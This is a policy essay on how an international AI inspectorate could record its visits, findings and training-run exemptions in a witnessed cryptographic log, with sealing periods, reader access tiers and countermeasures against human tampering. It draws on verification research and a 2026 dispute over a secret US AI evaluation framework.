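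Two reports describe how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. In Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and inspectors work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors have confirmed registry entries covering 7 million, only 200,000 are unexplained, so a run that needs a million chip-hours cannot have taken place there that month.

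In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking declared uses of chips from searching for undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Much of the hardware does not exist yet, but the sources that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

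Both reports focus on what a verifier can learn about the states and developers it checks. Baker and colleagues also warn that a verifier could leak secrets or gather too much power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A log of the verifier's own acts would let outsiders check whether it had kept to such limits.

### Logs of what the overseer does

Frankle and colleagues' log of surveillance orders already covers the acts of judges, who oversee investigators. Two designs from 2026 do something similar for public agencies.

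To speed up the licensing of nuclear reactors, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that AI agents working for the regulator and the applicant exchange messages under a common protocol. They estimate that this would cut a review from 42 months to 15. Every message goes into a signed, append-only docket on a neutral host. This includes the regulator's own acts, such as a formal request for more information, which starts a legal deadline. A named official must sign any binding act before it takes effect. Each message has one of four sensitivity labels, which determine who may read it, but even the most sensitive messages must be recorded. Both sides keep their internal deliberations out of the docket.

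This is close to what an AI inspectorate would need, but its ban on unrecorded communication applies only to software. Two agents cannot exchange information outside the docket, but an official and a reactor designer can still talk privately. American nuclear regulation has separate rules on private communication about contested cases, and an inspectorate would need similar ones. The system would also need witnesses, because the neutral host could show two readers different dockets.

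*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses an AI model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and its marking scheme secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them. Secure hardware signs a record of which model, marking scheme and application produced each score, and the agency enters the record in a log like those of Certificate Transparency. The agency also logs a commitment to the approved model and marking scheme on the day it adopts them, so it cannot later change what counted as the correct procedure.

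An inspectorate could commit to its criteria for exemptions in the same way. Bicakci points out that an agency that maintains this reference document itself has a conflict of interest, and prefers an independent custodian. The design covers only the machine's contribution, since a human panel makes the final award and records it separately. For exemptions, the human decision most needs a reliable record.

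### A secret framework in the United States

Events in 2026 show why outsiders might want such a record. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argued that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Within days, the government directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of two models, Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, 2026).

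By August the White House had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating models before their release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, leaving other companies, researchers and American allies to guess at them. In October, Conner called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

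The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, it did so because officials were choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or from experts outside the executive branch. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government released 132 pages in September and considers the disclosure very partial. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit that month.

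The refusal came on 30 October with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The 30 records have 60 pages in total:

- the framework itself, seven pages, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. They are dated from 25 June to 17 September.

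Even this bare list shows that the earliest message about trusted partners is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials seem to have been clearing customers before they had finished the rules.

But outsiders cannot check the index. The government compiled it after the lawsuit began, so readers have to trust the government about the dates. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, and the index describes no such record. The terms may not exist, the search may have missed them, or somebody may have left them out. If officials had logged a commitment to each record on the day they created the record, a judge could confirm that the framework in the file is the text they finished in July. The commitments would not help anyone find a record that officials had never logged.

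### What the inspectorate would log

The AI inspectorate imagined in earlier sections has the same need for secrecy. Suppose its members include two rival blocs of governments and several neutral countries. Its log could have six types of entry.

| Entry | What it records | Who submits it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An application, a refusal, a breach report or a planned visit | The sender, who gets a signed receipt | Next weekly batch |
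| Visit | The place, the date, the inspectors' names and commitments to their notes | Each inspector separately | Notes the same evening, the rest in the next batch |
| Finding | What the inspectors concluded, even if they found no fault | The inspectors, with any dissent | 30 days after the visit |
| Exemption | The training run, its size limit, the conditions and the end date | Two officials from different governments | Next weekly batch, and no legal effect before then |
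| Renewal | The new end date and the finding that supports it | Two officials from different governments | Before the exemption ends |
| Lapse | The end of an exemption and the reason for it | Any authorised official | Next weekly batch, or at once in an emergency |

The inspectorate publishes a batch every Friday with a new tree head, even if nothing has happened that week. Backdating a decision within the week gains nothing, because an exemption takes effect only when a witnessed tree head covers it.

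Each January the inspectorate logs its schedule of required visits for the year, with commitments in place of the dates of surprise visits.

The entries about one developer form a numbered file. As in key transparency, the inspectorate gives each entry a disguised label, computed from the developer's company registration number and the entry's position in the file. The inspectorate can then prove to Acme, or to a court, that Acme's file contains entries 0 to 15 and no entry 16.

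### Who may read it

Each entry contains two commitments, one to the full text and one to an index line that gives the entry type, case number, developer, date of the act and next deadline.

| Reader | What they can read at once | What they can read later |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Tree heads, disguised labels and commitments | Index lines after one year, texts after two |
| The developer | Its own file, except inspectors' notes and the dates of surprise visits | The notes after two years |
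| Member governments | All index lines, except the dates of surprise visits | Texts after two years, or sooner if the court allows it |
| A court chosen by the members | Any text it asks for | |

Every text opens after two years, so readers can't infer an entry's type from its opening date. The court keeps a second copy of every salt.

The drawback of this timetable is that the public learns of an exemption only after it has ended, because exemptions last six months at most. Until then, any objections have to come from member governments. They can see that Acme has an exemption but not its terms, and must go to the court to learn more.

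Developers will want some details to stay secret for longer. The inspectorate can allow for this by committing to each paragraph separately, with its own salt, and joining these commitments in a small Merkle tree whose root serves as the commitment to the whole text. If it later opens eight of ten paragraphs, it also supplies the commitments for the other two. Readers can then recompute the root to confirm that the eight paragraphs are unaltered, and see where the missing two belong.

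A developer that wants to redact a finding or delay its publication must send a notice, which goes in the log, and the court decides. The developer can therefore keep part of a finding hidden for a while, but cannot change the wording or conceal that something is missing.

Even with 1,000 entries a year of a kilobyte each, the public part of the log would grow by only a megabyte a year, so any newspaper could keep a complete copy.

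### One exemption from application to disclosure

Suppose Acme's file has 12 entries, numbered 0 to 11, when Acme decides to train a model with twice the permitted computing power.

1. On Tuesday 2 March 2027, Acme applies for an exemption and receives a signed receipt for case 57. The application becomes entry 12 in its file in Friday's batch.
2. On Wednesday 17 March, two inspectors from rival governments visit Acme's data centre. Each logs a commitment to their own notes that evening, and Acme signs a statement that the visit took place. The visit becomes entry 13.
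3. On Wednesday 7 April, the inspectors sign their finding. Acme's safeguards are adequate, but too many employees can copy the model. The finding becomes entry 14 on 9 April, a week before the deadline.
4. On Tuesday 13 April, two officials sign an exemption for one training run. It ends on 14 October and requires Acme to restrict access to the model within a month. It becomes entry 15 on Friday 16 April, and takes effect that afternoon when seven of the ten witnesses have signed the tree head.
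5. Acme sends the exemption, an inclusion proof and the signed tree head to the company that rents it chips. That company's software checks them, and the run starts on Monday 19 April.
6. Acme finishes in September and does not ask for a renewal. The lapse becomes entry 16 on Friday 15 October.
7. In April 2028 the index line of entry 15 opens, and the public learns that Acme had an exemption.
8. In April 2029 the text opens. The court has agreed to keep one paragraph about Acme's hardware sealed for another year, and readers check the rest against the commitment of 16 April 2027.

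Suppose that in June 2027 a member government suspects that the exemption is too generous. It has seen the index line and asks the court to examine the text. The court obtains the text from the inspectorate, recomputes the commitment with its own copy of the salts, and confirms that this is the text the officials signed in April. It can also read the finding and both inspectors' notes and judge whether they support the exemption. If officials had since added a condition to make themselves look more careful, the commitment would not match.

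### Six attempts to cheat

| Attempt | What exposes or defeats it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials backdate an exemption to cover a run that has already started | The exemption is missing from earlier witnessed tree heads and protects nothing before it appears | The authorities decide not to punish the early start |
| Officials grant an exemption and never log it | A proof that Acme's file has no such entry makes the exemption worthless in court | Acme needs only a promise that nobody will enforce the limit |
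| The inspectorate buries a bad finding | Member governments see a visit with no finding after 30 days, and the court can open the notes | Everyone at the visit agrees on a mild finding |
| Inspectors never make a required visit | The January schedule has no matching visit | Acme and the inspectors invent a visit together |
| The inspectorate shows a split view | Honest witnesses refuse to sign the second version | Four of the ten witnesses cheat |
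| A thief signs an exemption with stolen keys | Officials receive a weekly list of everything signed in their names | The exemption is valid until an official cancels it |

In the last case, the log offers no way to tell a thief's signature from the owner's. To forge an exemption, a thief must steal keys from two officials from different governments. If the thief gets the exemption into Friday's batch, the witnesses will sign the tree head, because they check only that the new log extends the old one. But the false exemption will then be in Acme's file and in the index that every member government reads. The two officials will find it in their weekly lists and log a lapse the same day.

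Suppose a thief steals the key for signing tree heads, adds a false entry to last week's log, and persuades the witnesses to sign the result. When the inspectorate sends its own tree head, the witnesses refuse it because it does not extend the one they have just signed, and the inspectorate then knows that somebody else has its key. If the inspectorate's tree head arrives first, the witnesses refuse the thief's.

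An official might also falsely claim a theft to disown an embarrassing exemption. The rules should therefore give officials a week to dispute anything on their lists, and hold them responsible for whatever they have not disputed by then.

### Findings that nobody wants

The log protects exemptions better than it protects findings, because a developer needs to prove its exemption. Acme will spend months and a great deal of money on a training run, so it will insist on an entry, keep the proof and complain if the wording is wrong.

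Nobody at Acme wants to keep proof of a bad finding, and the inspectorate may not want to either. It may have granted Acme an exemption the year before and would look careless, or its largest member may regard Acme as a national asset. A domain's owner has a reason to object if a false certificate for it appears in a log, but a suppressed finding may harm only people who have never heard of the inspection.

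The inspectorate's rules can give developers some reason to want findings by making an exemption valid only if it cites a recent finding. Acme would then make sure a finding existed, though it would press for a mild one. It might also withdraw its application as soon as a visit went badly, so the rules must require a finding after every visit, whatever happens to the application.

The inspectors' notes guard against findings that are milder than what the inspectors saw. Each inspector commits to their notes on the evening of the visit, before anyone has had time to negotiate the wording. Suppose an inspector writes that Acme's engineers had switched off a monitoring system, and three weeks later the finding describes monitoring as satisfactory. If a model then causes an accident, the court can open the notes and ask why the two differ. An inspector who knows this will be more reluctant to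 sign such a finding. Inspectors may respond by taking vaguer notes, so the rules should at least require them to answer a fixed list of questions.

The choice of inspectors also matters. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Suppose each inspector has a 70% chance of keeping quiet about a concealed fault. If they choose independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 49% with two inspectors and 24% with four. Colleagues from one ministry with the same superior do not choose independently, so adding more of them may do little to increase the chance that someone reports the fault. An inspector from a rival government has a different superior, who would probably welcome the report.

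Routine visits remain the weak point, because a developer that isn't seeking an exemption doesn't need a finding and may persuade the inspectors to leave a fault out of their notes.

### Rival states as witnesses

Governments that distrust one another make good witnesses. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, four dishonest witnesses can make a split view possible, and four absent ones can halt the log. So each of two rival blocs should supply three witnesses, and neutral bodies such as universities and courts should supply the other four. With only three witnesses, neither bloc can by itself help the inspectorate hide an exemption from the other bloc or stop the log by refusing to sign.

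This arrangement fails if the two blocs want to keep the same secret. Each might accept a generous exemption for the other's leading developer, and together they would control six witnesses. The neutral witnesses could not prevent a split view, but they could expose it by publishing the tree heads they had signed.

A government can witness the log without reading a rival's secrets, but its intelligence service will copy every public commitment and keep it for decades. The inspectorate should therefore use commitments that hide their contents unconditionally.

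Disputes are harder to handle. If one government suspects that another's developer received an improper exemption, it will want to see evidence that the developer considers a trade secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a possible solution for AI treaties in which both sides oversee a secure data centre. One side makes commitments while it runs its computations. Later it brings the secret data to the neutral data centre, where software confirms that the data match the commitments, runs a test and releases only the result. The side that sets the test can also keep parts of it secret so that the other side cannot prepare.

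The two governments could use such a centre to check whether an exemption stayed below the treaty's limit on computing power. But a check of this kind can't determine whether an inspection was competent, so the court would still need people with permission to read the file. Harack also doubts that today's secure hardware could withstand a determined attack by a great power, and expects a more robust system to take a few years of research and engineering.

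### Who would refuse an unlogged exemption

Certificate Transparency works because browsers automatically reject unlogged certificates. An inspectorate's exemptions have no equivalent automatic check. A court can refuse to recognise an unlogged exemption, but only after somebody has sued, and by then the training run it allowed may be over.

The owner of the chips is the closest equivalent. Many developers rent computing power, and a law could forbid their providers to start a run above the limit unless the developer supplies an exemption, an inclusion proof and a tree head with enough signatures. The provider's software could check all three quickly. This would work less well for a developer that owns its data centres or belongs to the same corporate group as its provider.

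Chips could also make this check. Baker and colleagues discuss security features in AI chips that would record what the chips do, and a stricter version might prevent a large run from starting without a logged exemption. But they advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules. A software fault or a hostile official could halt legitimate work around the world. For now, a developer with its own chips would probably face consequences only from the courts, its insurers and its customers.

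### Whether governments would agree

The American case suggests that governments may refuse. Officials withheld all seven pages of the framework, saying its release could cause "grave damage to national security". An inspectorate cannot work this way, because outsiders cannot judge an exemption without knowing the rule it relaxes. At a minimum, its members would have to publish the limit and the grounds for exceeding it.

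The case is more encouraging about individual decisions. The Vaughn index gave the date, length and general subject of every withheld record, which is more than the public would learn from the inspectorate's log in its first year. The officials evidently thought they could reveal this much without harm. But they did so only because of a lawsuit, and months after most of the events, whereas a log shows within a week that something has happened.

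Commitments reveal so little that a government can accept them and still protect its secrets. A government that wants to be free to change its account later will object to them, though it will probably cite secrecy as the reason. Negotiators could test this by offering longer sealing periods in exchange for prompt commitments. If the government still refused, that would show secrecy was not its only concern.

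Governments may also join and then fail to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. An inspectorate's founding treaty should make a missed opening date a violation too, so that the other members would not have to prove what the sealed text contained.

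### Accurate records of poor inspections

A perfect log of careless inspections might do harm by making the inspectorate look trustworthy. Critics have made a similar complaint about the public registers in which some governments list the algorithms they use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a warning about "ethics theater", in which visible but empty measures create a false sense of oversight. The body that uses an algorithm usually also writes its register entry, and nobody has to verify what it writes.

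Logs with cryptographic proofs may make the problem worse, because readers can easily mistake proof that a record is unchanged for proof that it is true. Bicakci says that the grant agency's evidence does not show that a score was fair or scientifically correct. The inspectorate's methods may be weak even if its staff are diligent. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating AI models is still in its early stages, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can be easy to verify without reducing the risk it addresses.

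One reply is to use the log to test the inspections. Suppose the inspectorate makes 60 visits a year. A randomness beacon picks 12 of the sites, and a second team inspects each of them within three weeks, without seeing the first team's findings. If the first teams reported serious faults at two of the 12 sites and the second teams reported them at seven, the first inspections were probably poor. The first findings are already in the log, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the second set. Both teams might miss the same faults, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence of good inspections than disagreement would be of poor ones.

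The inspectorate should also state prominently what an inclusion proof means, because a developer that advertises its inspection as "verified" is relying on readers to misunderstand the word.

### Who can act on the evidence

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* also reports the argument that openness produces accountability only if a critical audience can interpret the information and act on it. Few citizens will compare a finding with an inspector's notes. The readers who matter are journalists, researchers, rival developers and officials of other member governments. Of these, only the officials can read the index lines in the first year.

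Even an expert reader may have no power to force a response. A newspaper that noticed a visit without a finding could only publish the story, which the inspectorate might ignore.

The founding treaty could reduce this problem by settling the consequences in advance:

- If a finding is more than 30 days late, the inspectorate may not grant or renew any exemption for that developer.
- If the inspectorate misses an opening date, the court publishes the text from its own copy, apart from any paragraphs it has agreed to keep sealed.
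- If two conflicting tree heads appear, exemptions logged after the fork have no effect until the court has examined them.

These penalties are narrower than the ones browsers used, and they do not punish developers whose exemptions are in order. The first penalty would also give a developer a reason to press for an overdue finding, even an unfavourable one. The last penalty might temporarily affect some honest developers, but only those whose exemptions were in doubt.

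A court still has to apply the penalties. If only member governments can bring a case, they may agree to ignore each other's missing findings. The court should therefore also hear complaints from developers, from the inspectorate's own staff and from anyone who can present two conflicting tree heads. A complaint based on conflicting tree heads needs no secret information, and the court can check the evidence in seconds.
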